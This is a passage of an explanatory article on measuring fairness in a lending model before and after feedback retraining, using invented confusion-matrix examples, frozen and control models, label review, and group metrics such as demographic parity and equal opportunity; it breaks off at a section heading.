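# Measuring group and individual fairness together before and after a model is retrained

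## Decisions, groups and retraining: the background

Algorithmic fairness is the field of research that studies whether automated decisions treat people justly and tries to measure this with numbers called fairness metrics. Researchers usually compute these metrics for a single model at a single moment, but organisations retrain their models when new data arrive or when people object to the decisions. Retraining can improve one fairness metric while worsening another. Anyone who wants to know whether the new version is fairer than the old one therefore has to compare the two on several metrics and decide how to interpret mixed results. Lending is a convenient example because the decision is a plain yes or no and the lender can record the outcome, repayment or default.

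### How a loan model decides

A lender might use a model to accept or reject loan applications. The model learns from past cases, for which the lender has each applicant's details, such as income and employment, and the *true label*, which is the actual outcome, in this case whether the person repaid. The lender doesn't yet know the label of a new applicant, so the model computes a *score*, a number that should rise with the chance of repayment. It accepts the applicant if the score reaches a fixed cut-off, called the *threshold*.

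Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* is an interactive explanation of lending decisions made by comparing each applicant's score with a threshold. Ideally, everyone who will repay would score above everyone who will default, but in practice their scores overlap, so every threshold produces mistakes. If the threshold is low, the lender gives loans to many people who default, and if it is high, the lender refuses many who would have repaid.

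The model accepts applicant x when s(x) ≥ t, where s is the score and t the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) uses this notation to work out when a small change in a score alters a decision. The paper studies the tiny differences that arise when different hardware does a model's arithmetic, but its reasoning also applies to retraining if the threshold stays the same. If an applicant's score moves by δ, the decision can flip only if the old score was within |δ| of the threshold. The number of changed decisions in a group therefore depends on how many of its members have scores near the threshold and on which way those scores move, so the same retraining can change many more decisions in one group than in another.

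Once the true labels are known, every applicant falls into one of four cells, which together make up the *confusion matrix*. With acceptance as the positive decision, the cells are:

- true positives (TP): repayers whom the model accepts;
- false negatives (FN): repayers whom the model rejects;
- false positives (FP): defaulters whom the model accepts;
- true negatives (TN): defaulters whom the model rejects.

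Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention. Many credit-risk models predict default instead of repayment, so their false positives are applicants who would have repaid but were turned away. False-positive rates from two lenders are comparable only if both count the same kind of mistake.

The *true-positive rate*, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of repayers whom the model accepts. The *false-positive rate*, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of defaulters whom it accepts. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who repay, or (TP + FN) divided by the number of people in the group. It depends on the applicants, not the model, so it is the same for any two models that a lender tests on the same people. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that match the true label, and it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

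Lenders rarely weigh false positives and false negatives equally. In the hypothetical bank of Wattenberg and colleagues, a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700. The consequences are different for applicants. A false negative means being denied a loan they could have afforded, and a false positive means taking on a debt they will fail to repay.

### Protected attributes, groups and individuals

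A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (available on GovInfo) forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

The reach of that prohibition is in dispute. A lender might treat someone worse because of a protected attribute, or might apply a neutral-looking rule that has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, which lawyers call disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule that narrows its regulation under the act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test" and declared that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection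 Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October to challenge the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Many fairness metrics measure effects, not motives, so the outcome of the dispute affects how much legal weight a bad result carries in American lending, though not how the metrics are computed.

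A model satisfies *group fairness* when some statistic of its decisions is equal, or nearly so, for people with different values of a protected attribute. The statistic might be the acceptance rate, the true-positive rate, or the share of accepted people who go on to repay. A model satisfies *individual fairness* when it treats similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces this idea back to Aristotle and says its main practical difficulty is that somebody has to define "similar". Two applicants with the same income and different postcodes may or may not count as similar, and the data can't determine whether they do. Some individual metrics avoid this problem by measuring how evenly the benefits and losses from the model's errors are spread across people.

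A model can do well on one kind of fairness and badly on the other. Suppose a lender accepted 60% of applicants by lottery. Apart from chance variation, every group would have the same acceptance rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate. Yet of two applicants with identical finances, one might get the loan and the other might not, purely by chance.

Group metrics also conflict with one another. Wattenberg and colleagues simulate a "blue" and an "orange" population who are equally likely to repay but whose scores follow different distributions. If the bank sets the most profitable single threshold for everyone, the orange group gets fewer loans, and orange repayers are at a disadvantage. If the bank adjusts the thresholds so that both groups receive loans at the same rate, blue repayers are at a disadvantage instead. A third rule gives repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan,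 but the overall acceptance rates then differ again. Each rule has some merit, and the bank has to choose one.

### Many metrics for one model

*Metric multiplicity* is the existence of many defensible fairness metrics that can give different verdicts on the same model. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, report that over 20 exist. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list twenty in a table. Ten compare groups or subgroups, five concern individuals, four examine the decision procedure, and one fits none of these categories. The metrics vary partly because different decisions do different harm. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) recommends comparing true-positive rates for a test that detects a severe disease, because the people at risk are the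 sick people the test misses. For criminal risk assessment, it recommends comparing false-positive rates. If a tool wrongly flags 10% of low-risk people in one group and 30% in another, low-risk people in the second group are three times as likely to face an undeserved penalty. A loan model can do harm through either kind of error, so a lender has good reasons to compare both rates and could reasonably consider other metrics too.

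The field's terminology makes matters worse. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called it "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and the problem persists. In Bian and You's catalogue, "statistical parity" is another name for the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, and some authors also use it for the gap between one group's rate and the overall rate. Two audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers for "statistical parity".

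Metric multiplicity, in which one model is judged by different fairness metrics, is distinct from *fairness multiplicity*. Researchers use the latter term when several models perform about equally well but, in the words of *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), "satisfy different fairness criteria or meet the same criteria to varying degrees". A comparison before and after retraining involves both, because it applies many metrics to two models.

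### Why retrain on people's judgements

In most projects, a technical specialist chooses among the metrics. *Stakeholders* are the people with an interest in the outcome of the decisions. For a loan model, they include applicants, the loan officers who use the model, and the wider public, who may become applicants. Most have no training in machine learning, and few could say whether they prefer equal acceptance rates or equal true-positive rates. But when shown a particular application and its outcome, they can say whether the decision seems fair.

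*Feedback retraining* uses those judgements as training data. Stakeholders review individual decisions and mark the ones they consider unfair, and the developers then retrain the model on data that include the corrections. Taka and colleagues, who tried this with lay people and a loan model, give several reasons for it. No fairness metric is universally accepted, the right one depends on context, and experts and the people affected may disagree about what fairness is. People may also care about attributes that the law does not protect. The researchers suggest that asking people to judge cases could spare experts from having to select the metric and the attributes themselves.

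A mark of "unfair" on one loan application doesn't show which fairness metric should improve. The person who made it may have been thinking of the applicant's age, or may simply have believed that someone with that income could afford the loan. Retraining on many such marks produces a new model whose effects on different groups nobody chose directly. The experts had hoped to avoid choosing metrics, but they still need them to measure those effects.

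Taka and colleagues therefore measured their models on a *battery*, a full set of fairness metrics computed on each version, with five group metrics and two individual ones. They computed each group metric separately for gender, marital status and age, so every version of the model had seventeen fairness scores. It would be surprising if all seventeen moved in the same direction.

### An invented example

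In this invented example, a lender tests two versions of its model on the same 1,000 applicants. The *frozen model* is the old version, kept unchanged for comparison, and the *updated model* is the version after feedback retraining. The applicants belong to two groups that differ in one protected attribute. Group A has 400 repayers and 200 defaulters, and group B has 200 of each.

| Group | Model | Repayers accepted (TP) | Repayers rejected (FN) | Defaulters accepted (FP) | Defaulters rejected (TN) |
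|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Frozen | 320 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| A | Updated | 316 | 84 | 64 | 136 |
| B | Frozen | 140 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| B | Updated | 150 | 50 | 62 | 138 |

In the first row, the frozen model accepts 320 of the 400 repayers in group A (a true-positive rate of 80%) and 60 of the group's 200 defaulters (a false-positive rate of 30%).

The frozen model makes 760 correct decisions and the updated model 740, so accuracy falls from 76% to 74%. If the lender gained $300 on each repaid loan and lost $700 on each default, like Wattenberg and colleagues' hypothetical bank, its profit on these applicants would fall by about a quarter, from $68,000 to $51,600. Profit would fall more sharply than accuracy because most of the new mistakes are loans to people who default.

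The base rates differ too. Two thirds of group A repay, and half of group B. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Alexandra Chouldechova proved what Ferrara calls the impossibility theorem of fairness. When base rates differ, no model can give both groups the same true-positive rate, the same false-positive rate and the same repayment rate among the people it accepts, except in special cases such as a model without errors. Suppose a third model accepted 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. In group A it would accept 320 repayers and 60 defaulters, and 84% of its loans would be repaid. In group B it would accept 160 repayers and 60 defaulters, and 73% would be repaid. The repayment rates differ because group B has more defaulters for every repayer. Retraining cannot bring every group metric to its ideal value on this population. Even a model without errors would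 accept two thirds of group A and half of group B, so the acceptance rates would still differ.

After retraining, 10 more repayers and 22 more defaulters in group B get a loan. In group A, four fewer repayers and four more defaulters get one. The updated model therefore changes the decision for at least 40 applicants. The true number could be higher, because a repayer who loses a loan and another who gains one cancel out in the table.

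People who worry that the lender turns away creditworthy applicants in group B will welcome the ten extra acceptances, but anyone who has watched a family struggle with a loan it could not repay will look at the 22 and wonder whether group B has gained much. The raw counts cannot settle whether the updated model is fairer than the frozen one, partly because group A has 200 more people than group B.

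## Setting up the comparison between the old and the new model

Research on medical risk models, which hospitals update often, gives a lender little reason to expect that an audit done before retraining will still roughly hold afterwards. Gaps between groups can change because the model changed, because the people it scores changed, or both, so a comparison of the two versions is useful only if it separates these causes.

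### Why an old audit does not carry over

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, analysed 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on cases from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then ran two versions of each model on the next ten years of cases. They left one version unchanged and updated the other when an automatic detector found that its *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, had deteriorated for patients as a whole. They updated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. Every quarter the researchers compared women with men and Black patients with White patients.

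At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. Without updates, this gap widened for all three outcomes. Updating the models returned the gap to about its original size for readmission, reversed part of the widening for mortality, and made no difference for pneumonia.

The pneumonia model's calibration changed in the opposite direction. Without updating, the calibration gap between the sexes shrank, but this was hardly an improvement, because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating helped men more, probably because the data included ten times as many operations on men, and so it left a wider gap than not updating.

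Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They judged some trends by eye and did not correct for the number of tests. Their updates only adjusted the models' existing scores, whereas feedback retraining fits a new model, so we have even less reason to expect old results to hold afterward.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict when each of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes would have a week with repeated episodes of severe high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, and at each step they either kept the first model or retrained it in one of three ways. The table gives the average gap between two groups in the true-positive rate (the share of high-risk weeks that the model flagged).

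| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest batch only | Random subset of past data | All past data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Household income | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining on the latest batch cut the gap between the sexes by more than a third and slightly widened the gap between age groups. Bilionis and colleagues write that this strategy consistently amplified disparities, but their averages for sex show the opposite. Each dataset had fewer than 200 participants, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Retraining also flipped up to 7% of individual predictions from one version to the next, and 4.2% of older children had unstable predictions, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. An audit of the first model alone would not have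 revealed any of these changes.

### The frozen model and the held-out set

Davis and colleagues could measure the effect of updating because they kept the original model running beside the updated one. If they had only compared the gaps in 2014 with those in 2023, they could not have separated that effect from the effect of ten years of change in patients and surgery.

The invented lender from the previous section faces the same difficulty. Its frozen model accepts 70% of group B's repayers and 20% of its defaulters. With 200 of each, it accepts 180 of 400 applicants, or 45%. Suppose that next year 240 of group B's 400 applicants are repayers. The same model then accepts 168 repayers and 32 defaulters, or 50% of applicants. If group A's rate stays at 63%, the gap in acceptance rates falls from 18 to 13 percentage points although the model is unchanged. A lender that had retrained in the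 meantime and compared last year's audit with this year's would have credited the retraining with that drop.

The remedy is to run both models on the same people. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) do this in every reporting period. They score the same fresh records with the updated model and the frozen one, then subtract the frozen model's gap from the updated model's gap. The base rates are then the same for both models, and only people who receive different decisions from the two models can change the gap. Each audit can use different records, and new ones are better if the applicants have changed, as long as both models score them.

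These records must form a *held-out set*, meaning data that was not used to build either model. If information from the set reaches the training process, which engineers call *leakage*, the results no longer show how the model treats new people. Ceross and Zhu also keep their records out of every decision about updating. A team that tries ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best fairness scores on the held-out set has, in effect, trained on that set, even if none of its records were in the training data.

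Retraining can easily cause leakage, because developers often retrain on all the data collected so far, which may include the records they held out to test the old model. The updated model would then be tested on records it was trained on, while the old model would be tested on records it had not seen. Repeat applicants cause a similar problem when their applications appear in both the training and test data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 emergency department visits by 50,323 patients and kept all of each patient's visits on the same side of the split. A lender should do the same with people who apply more than once.

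Feedback can also leak test data into training. If a stakeholder marks the rejection of a held-out applicant as unfair, and the developers add that application to the training data with its label reversed, the updated model learns the opposite of the label the lender will later use to score it. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, but here it can make the updated model look worse. In their first study, Taka and colleagues avoided this by collecting feedback on 1,000 applications that were separate from the 30,000 used for testing. Their account of the second study is less clear, because it describes the 100 applications shown to participants first as an addition to the training and test data and then as part of the test set. If they were in the test set, the researchers trained models with feedback on these applications and then tested the models on the same applications.

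### Preprocessing, groups and weights

Before an application reaches a model, software fills in missing values and rescales the numbers. This *preprocessing* is part of the model, as it is for Ceross and Zhu. Suppose the frozen model's training data had an average income of $40,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000. The frozen model's software converts an income of $40,000 to 0. If the new training data have an average of $44,000 and the same standard deviation, the new software converts that income to −0.2. A lender that fed this value to the frozen model would be testing a model it never used. Each version therefore needs its own preprocessing, applied to the same raw records.

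Any step applied to the model's scores has to stay fixed too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a test of ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that adjusts decision thresholds to satisfy a chosen fairness constraint. Runs with the same settings gave different results because the tool makes some decisions at random. The researchers had fixed the random seeds of their models but not the tool's separate seed.

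The definition of the groups matters as much as the software, especially for age, which has no natural dividing line. Suppose a model accepts 30 of 100 applicants under 25, 50 of 100 aged 25 to 29, and 240 of 400 aged 30 or over. If the lender divides the groups at 25, the acceptance rates are 30% and 58%, a gap of 28 percentage points. If it divides them at 30, the rates are 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. A lender that moved the line from 25 to 30 between audits could report an 8-point improvement without changing any decisions. The lender should keep the same dividing line in both audits, use each person's age at the date of application, and decide in advance how many people a group needs to be included.

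When each record in a dataset stands for many people, we must also choose whether to weight records by the number of people they represent. Ceross and Zhu illustrate this with US census data and a model that predicts employment. When they counted every record equally, regular updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points relative to the frozen model. When they weighted the records, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points, even though the predictions were the same. The average false-positive rate for Black people rose in both calculations, so they were worse off by this measure even when the gap narrowed.

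### The same threshold or the same acceptance rate

With the threshold unchanged, the invented lender's frozen model accepts 560 of the 1,000 applicants and its updated model accepts 592. Both models accept 380 applicants from group A, while acceptances from group B rise from 180 to 212. The gap in acceptance rates shrinks from 18.3 to 10.3 percentage points. Part of that change may come from the updated model accepting more applicants overall, rather than from how it ranks the two groups.

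To check, the lender could raise the updated model's threshold until it accepts 560 people again. This would drop the 32 accepted applicants with the lowest scores, but the lender cannot tell from the counts alone which groups they belong to. The gap would return to its original 18.3 points if all 32 belong to group B, and fall to 5 points if they all belong to group A.

Comparing the models at the same threshold shows what will happen to each group if the lender adopts the updated model without changing the cut-off. Comparing them at the same acceptance rate shows whether the updated model ranks applicants differently enough to change who gets a loan when the number of loans stays the same. A lender with a fixed budget will care most about the second comparison. Everyone else should look at both, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing before and after retraining. For instance,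 developers often give extra weight to rare outcomes in the training data, and changing those weights can raise or lower all the scores together.

Siddappa and colleagues used both designs. Their models ranked emergency patients by risk, and in the main analysis each model flagged the same percentage of visits to keep clinicians' workload the same. In a further check, they set a fixed risk cut-off using separate validation data. A lender that wants to use a matched threshold in practice should also choose it on separate data. Adjusting it on the held-out set is fine for diagnosis, but the match won't hold exactly for future applicants.

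### When only the arithmetic changes

Even when the model, records and threshold are fixed, the scores can change with the number of digits the computer uses in its calculations, which engineers often reduce to save time and memory. Zhang and Chu measured how this affects fairness audits of small prediction models and two language models.

In their most striking case, a language model with 24 billion parameters predicted whether each person in 20,000 Californian census records had a job. The researchers compared the shares of men and women it classified as employed, and counted a gap of more than 0.05 as a failure. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model classified 45% of people as employed and failed, with a gap of 0.0567. With 8-bit numbers and different serving software, it classified 54% as employed and passed, with a gap of 0.0417.

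Most of the 8-bit version's apparent improvement came from selecting more people, so the result doesn't show that this version is fairer. When Zhang and Chu let both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit gap was 0.0541 and the model failed again. Weighting the records to represent California's population also reduced the change, from 0.0550 to 0.0478, although the verdict still flipped. Because the 8-bit setup alters the stored model and uses different software, Zhang and Chu attribute the result to the whole configuration and not to arithmetic alone.

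Ordinary changes in arithmetic, which leave the stored model identical and alter only the rounding during calculation, caused much less trouble. For the 24-billion-parameter model, they changed 23 of 89,133 decisions across four tasks. They reversed no audit verdicts for any model under the prespecified unweighted tests. The one reversal appeared in a later analysis with survey weights, where a smaller language model's gap rose from 0.04999 to just over 0.05. A lender has little reason to worry about this kind of rounding, but it does have reason to run the frozen and updated models on the same software at the same precision, preferably those it will use for real applicants.

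Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. This changed 3.4% to 8% of decisions, depending on the task, and 6 of 60 audit verdicts. The effect was far larger than that of ordinary arithmetic, which had changed at most 31 of the original network's decisions on any task.

### Control retraining

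If a new random seed alone can change the fairness results substantially, a difference between the frozen and the updated model is weak evidence that the feedback had an effect. In *control retraining*, the developers retrain the model by the same procedure, with the same recent data, settings and software as for the updated model, and leave out only the stakeholders' feedback.

Suppose the invented lender does this and the control accepts 146 of group B's 200 repayers. Its true-positive rate is then 73%, compared with 70% for the frozen model and 75% for the updated one. Of the 5-point rise, 3 points would have come from retraining anyway and 2 from the feedback. The comparison with the frozen model still matters because applicants experience the full 5-point rise. But a lender that wants to say "listening to people made our model fairer" can claim only 2 points, and only after enough runs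 to show that the difference is more than chance. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that six runs with different seeds disagreed about the size of group disparities.

Taka and colleagues report their results as percentage changes from the initial model. These changes combine the effect of the feedback with the effect of retraining.

Siddappa and colleagues studied what happens when a hospital adds laboratory results to a model that previously did without them, including for patients who have had no tests yet. They trained two new models, one with the laboratory results and a control with only the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted chance of admission. Among untested patients whom the hospital later admitted, the control flagged 18.8% and the updated model flagged 4.2%. At a second hospital, the figures were 22.6% and 4.9%. Because both models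 had been retrained, the researchers could attribute the loss to the new data. The updated model flagged more of the admitted patients overall, so the overall figures alone would have hidden this loss.

Control retraining rules out the seed, the newer data and the software as explanations, but not the possibility that any set of altered labels would have had a similar effect. When developers turn "unfair" marks into training data by reversing labels, the reversals can change a model's fairness whatever the reasons behind the marks.

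Two older studies show that flipping labels can help or do harm. Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2022), in *iFlipper*, improved individual fairness without involving stakeholders, using an algorithm that flipped as few labels as possible until similar people mostly had the same label. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports an experiment that randomly flipped training labels for a model that reads chest X-rays. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Flipping 1% of the women's training labels lowered the AUC for women from 0.781 to 0.725. The AUC for men, whose labels were unchanged, fell further, from 0.816 to 0.700.

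A second control therefore flips the same number of labels at random. If the updated model differs from this control, the difference comes from which cases people chose, not from how many labels changed. The flips also have to match in direction. If stakeholders turned 40 rejections into acceptances, the control should do the same to 40 randomly chosen rejections. Otherwise, the updated model may differ only because it learned to accept more people.

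Whether the random flips should also match the groups depends on what the lender wants to know. Suppose 30 of the 40 marked rejections belonged to group B. A control that flips 40 rejections at random, ignoring group, tests whether people's choices mattered at all, including their tendency to pick cases from group B. A control that flips 30 at random in group B and 10 elsewhere tests only whether it mattered which members of the group they picked. If the updated model beats the first control but only equals the second, the lender could have had the same effect by relabelling rejected members of group B at random, which would weaken the claim that people's judgements of individual cases had improved the model.

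Both controls need computing time but no further work from stakeholders. For a loan model of ordinary size that is cheap.

### Which labels count as true

The recorded outcomes in the held-out set have so far served as the true answers, but retraining on feedback makes them questionable. Suppose a stakeholder marks a rejection as unfair, and the updated model learns to accept similar people, some of whom have a recorded default. Accepting those people counts as a mistake under the recorded outcomes, even though it is what the stakeholder asked for.

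The problem affects only some metrics. The table lists the seven that Taka and colleagues used.

| Metric | What it measures | Uses recorded labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio (DPR) | lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest | No |
| Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) | a group's share of rejections minus its share of acceptances, among comparable applicants | No |
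| Consistency | how closely decisions match those for similar people | No |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | gap in true-positive rates | Yes |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates | Yes |
| Predictive parity difference (PPD) | gap in the share of accepted people who repay | Yes |
| Theil index | how unevenly the model's errors spread benefits over people | Yes |

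*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) draws the same distinction between demographic parity and equal opportunity. An updated model could therefore improve on DPR and get worse on AOD only because it followed people who disagreed with the recorded labels. Accuracy also depends on those labels, so we should expect it to fall somewhat after retraining on feedback.

In lending, the label records an event, and a stakeholder who calls a rejection unfair seldom denies that the default happened. They may think that the person deserved a chance on the information available at the time, or that an error by the lender caused the default. In other fields the label is itself a judgement, such as a manager's rating of an employee, and a stakeholder may dispute whether it was ever correct.

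Another difficulty is that a lender learns the outcome only for people it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that equal opportunity measured only on these people always shows a gap of zero. Every repayer among them was accepted, so the true-positive rate is 100% in each group, however many good applicants the lender has turned away. The invented example assumes that the outcomes of all 1,000 applicants are available. If the frozen model had made the real decisions, the lender would have no outcome for the 36 or more people whom only the updated model accepts, and the comparison depends on them. A lender can estimate the missing outcomes, which adds another model's errors to the audit, or it can grant loans to a random sample of rejected applicants and bear the losses.

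The simplest option is to score both models against the original labels. This takes no extra work and keeps the results comparable with earlier audits, but faulty labels can distort the measurement. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with models that outline parts of images. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels while keeping a clean copy. On one dataset, as they raised corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured with the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured with the clean ones. Loan records are a different kind of data, but the same reasoning applies to any label that is wrong more often for one group than for another.

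Alternatively, the lender can have people review the held-out records and correct the labels. Suppose reviewers find that 20 of group B's 200 recorded defaulters missed payments only because of the lender's billing errors, and relabel them as repayers. The frozen model accepted 2 of these 20, and the updated model accepts 14.

| Group B | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repayers accepted, original labels | 140 of 200 (70.0%) | 150 of 200 (75.0%) |
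| Repayers accepted, reviewed labels | 142 of 220 (64.5%) | 164 of 220 (74.5%) |
| Defaulters accepted, original labels | 40 of 200 (20.0%) | 62 of 200 (31.0%) |
| Defaulters accepted, reviewed labels | 38 of 180 (21.1%) | 48 of 180 (26.7%) |

With the reviewed labels, the gain for repayers is 10 percentage points instead of 5, and the rise in loans to defaulters is about 5.5 points instead of 11. The acceptance rate rises from 45% to 53% with either set of labels, because it doesn't depend on them.

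Review takes time and money, so the lender may have to use a smaller held-out set. The reviewers must not be the people who gave the feedback. Otherwise the lender trains and tests the model on the same opinions, and an improvement shows only that the model has learned them. Reviewers should not see either model's decision, and they should review a random selection of records, since checking only the cases on which the two models disagree would leave errors in the rest uncorrected. The lender also needs a rule for settling disagreements between reviewers.

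Scoring both models against both sets of labels is the most informative option if the lender has the resources for the review. It doubles the number of results for the four metrics that use labels, and some of these will conflict. When the same model does better on both sets, the dispute over the labels doesn't affect that comparison. When the results conflict, the lender has to decide whether "creditworthy" means that a person did repay or that the lender should have trusted them. It should decide this before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose the definition that makes the updated model look better.

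## Measuring differences between groups

Once the lender has used both models to score the same held-out applicants and has chosen its labels, it can compute every group metric from a few rates. The table shows these rates for the invented example, using the recorded outcomes.

| Rate | A, frozen | A, updated | B, frozen | B, updated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptance rate | 63.3% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
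| True-positive rate (TPR) | 80.0% | 79.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 30.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 31.0% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 84.2% | 83.2% | 77.8% | 70.8% |

The *positive predictive value*, also called precision, is TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted applicants who repay. Taka and colleagues use five group metrics, which compare the two groups as follows.

| Metric | Formula | Frozen | Updated |
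|---|---|---:|---:|
| DPR | lowest acceptance rate / highest acceptance rate | 0.711 | 0.837 |
| CDD, before dividing applicants into strata | B's share of rejections − B's share of acceptances | 0.179 | 0.103 |
| EOD | gap in TPR | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| AOD | (gap in TPR + gap in FPR) / 2 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| PPD | gap in PPV | 0.064 | 0.124 |

The ideal is 1 for DPR and 0 for the others, so four metrics improve while PPD gets worse, nearly doubling. Much of the literature sorts these metrics by the principle behind them. *Fairness in machine learning*, by de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, uses the standard names *independence* for equal acceptance rates, *separation* for equal error rates and *sufficiency* for equal predictive values.

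### Acceptance rates

Under DPR, any difference in acceptance rates is unfair, whatever its cause. The updated model still accepts 380 people from group A, so the whole improvement comes from the 32 extra acceptances in group B. DPR does not depend on whether those 32 people repay.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to requiring equal acceptance rates. First, a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass if the percentages matched. Second, the requirement rules out a perfect model when base rates differ. In the invented population, a perfect model would have a DPR of 0.75, which is worse than the updated model's DPR, even though the updated model makes 260 wrong decisions.

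Equal rates can still be a sensible goal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, mentions employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for selecting the same proportion of each group. A lender that distrusts its recorded outcomes might also prefer this metric, which doesn't use them.

Auditors often compare DPR with 0.8, and by that standard the frozen model fails and the updated model passes. The figure comes from the "four-fifths rule", a guideline of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt the rule, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out, so passing does not show that a lender complies with the act. The threshold spreads partly through software. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) compares fairness toolkits and finds that AI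 Fairness 360 displays the 0.8 line in its tutorial, while Fairlearn suggests no threshold. One data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn used the one from AI Fairness 360.

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) instead compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances, and a disparity exists if the first is larger. Group B makes up 220 of the frozen model's 440 rejections (50%) and 180 of its 560 acceptances (32.1%), a disparity of 0.179. "Conditional" means that we repeat this calculation within each stratum, a set of people who share chosen characteristics. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposed this conditional comparison as a minimum standard for statistical evidence in European discrimination cases. To get a single number, analysts usually average the results over the strata, weighting each by its size.

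Suppose the lender divides its applicants into two income bands.

| Income | Group | Applicants | Frozen model accepts | Updated model accepts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher | A | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Higher | B | 100 | 75 | 80 |
| Lower | A | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Lower | B | 300 | 105 | 132 |

With the frozen model, group B's disparity is 0 in the higher band and 0.051 in the lower one. Each band has 500 people, so CDD is 0.026. This is much lower than the overall disparity of 0.179 because three quarters of group B are in the lower band, where the model accepts fewer people from either group.

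With the updated model, CDD is −0.042, so group B now does slightly better than group A at similar incomes. Taka and colleagues list the ideal CDD as zero or less, and by that convention the update is an improvement. But a lender that wants people with similar incomes to have the same chances should look at the distance from zero, which has grown from 0.026 to 0.042. A lender has to decide beforehand which reading to use.

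*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* warns that conditioning on a variable that stands in for the protected attribute can mask a disparity. For example, if employers have underpaid group B for years, comparing people at the same income removes the effect of that underpayment from the measurement.

### Error rates

EOD is based on *equal opportunity*, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced and illustrated with lending. By this criterion, a model is unfair if people who would repay a loan are more likely to get one in one group than in another. The criterion places no requirement on how the model treats people who would default.

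In the example, EOD falls by 6 percentage points. Five come from the rise in group B's true-positive rate, and one comes from the fall in group A's, from 80% to 79%. Four fewer repayers in group A get a loan, but this lowers EOD and so looks like progress towards fairness. The effect is small here, but a model could bring EOD to zero just by rejecting enough of group A's repayers. A lender should therefore publish each group's true-positive rate alongside EOD.

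AOD also covers defaulters. It measures how far, on average, a model departs from *equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues define as groups having the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. They argue that this stricter criterion penalizes models that perform well only on the majority.

The false-positive gap in the example shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1 because the updated model accepts 31% of group B's defaulters instead of 20%. This accounts for 60% of the improvement in AOD. AOD improves by the same amount whether a loan is a benefit or mainly a harm to someone who later defaults. In the first case, group B's defaulters were at a disadvantage before and have now almost caught up. In the second, the update has removed an advantage group B had.

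### Repayment rates among the accepted

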